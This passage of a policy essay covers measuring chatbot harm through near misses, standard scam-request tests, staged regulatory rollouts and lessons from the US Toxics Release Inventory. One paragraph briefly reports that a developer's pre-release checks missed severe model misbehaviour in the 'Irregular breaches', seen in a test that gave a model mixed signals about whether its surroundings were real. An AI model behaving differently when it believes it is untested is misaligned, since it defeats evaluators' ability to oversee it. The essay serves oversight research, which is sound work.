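Near misses are more common than serious incidents. For the bank's chatbot, a near miss might be a harmful reply that the first filter let through and the second blocked. If one group averaged 100 near misses a year and the other 50, instead of 10 and 5 incidents, researchers could detect the difference in under six months.

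But the number of near misses reported depends even more on who is looking. A bank without a second filter would not see the replies its first filter missed, so it would report no near misses of this kind. Near misses are also useful only if they rise and fall with real harm. A bank may learn little about its exposure to fraud from a filter that blocks thousands of rude jokes.

Standard tests avoid the reporting problem because the tester decides how many attempts to make. If one chatbot helps with 4% of scam requests and another with 2%, a tester could detect the difference with 80% power by sending about 1,140 requests to each, which software could do in an afternoon. The registry could record the results next to the incidents for the same chatbot version.

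A test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not warn it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the Irregular breaches. It had never tried an exercise that gave a model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and that had no solution within the permitted area. Incident reports are still needed to find what tests leave out.

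Introducing a rule in stages would help show whether it caused a change. A regulator could choose 100 of 200 similar banks at random to start monthly scam tests in January, and have the rest start in July. Suppose near misses in the first group fell from 50 in the half-year before January to 30 in the half-year after, while those in the second group fell from 48 to 44. The second group's fall of 4 is roughly what would have happened without the rule, perhaps because models improved. The rule would therefore account for a reduction of about 16 in the first group. If the banks could choose when to start, the most careful ones might go first, and the difference between the groups would partly reflect that care.

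Even a random rollout can understate the effect of the rule if banks in different groups use the same model. If the first group's tests exposed a fault in a shared model and the provider fixed it for everyone, the second group would improve too. Grouping banks by model provider would reduce this problem but leave far fewer independent groups to compare.

### What happened when American factories had to disclose

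The Toxics Release Inventory offers decades of evidence on whether public reporting changes behaviour. Since 1987, many American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency first published national figures in 1989, and reported releases fell by nearly half over about a decade.

Some of that reduction seems to be real. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

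Other studies suggest that companies also moved waste off-site. *Toxics Release Information* (Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova, 1998) found that stock market losses after disclosure led chemical companies to release less at their own sites but send more waste elsewhere. The total amount of toxic waste they generated hardly changed. An AI developer could similarly hand a risky test to a contractor, so that any incident appeared under the contractor's name.

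Part of the decline resulted from the reporting rules. A factory has to report a chemical only if it makes or uses more than a set amount. A factory that drops just below that threshold can stop filing, and its reported releases fall to zero even though it still pollutes. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. An AI registry with a threshold for users or revenue should record why a firm stops filing, so that nobody mistakes its absence for an improvement.

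*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the monitor readings. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the reports also did not follow the pattern expected of accurate figures.

The researchers could make that comparison only because the monitors kept running regardless of what the factories reported. Similarly, a regulator could send the same set of scam requests to a random sample of chatbots every month, including those whose owners had reported no incidents.
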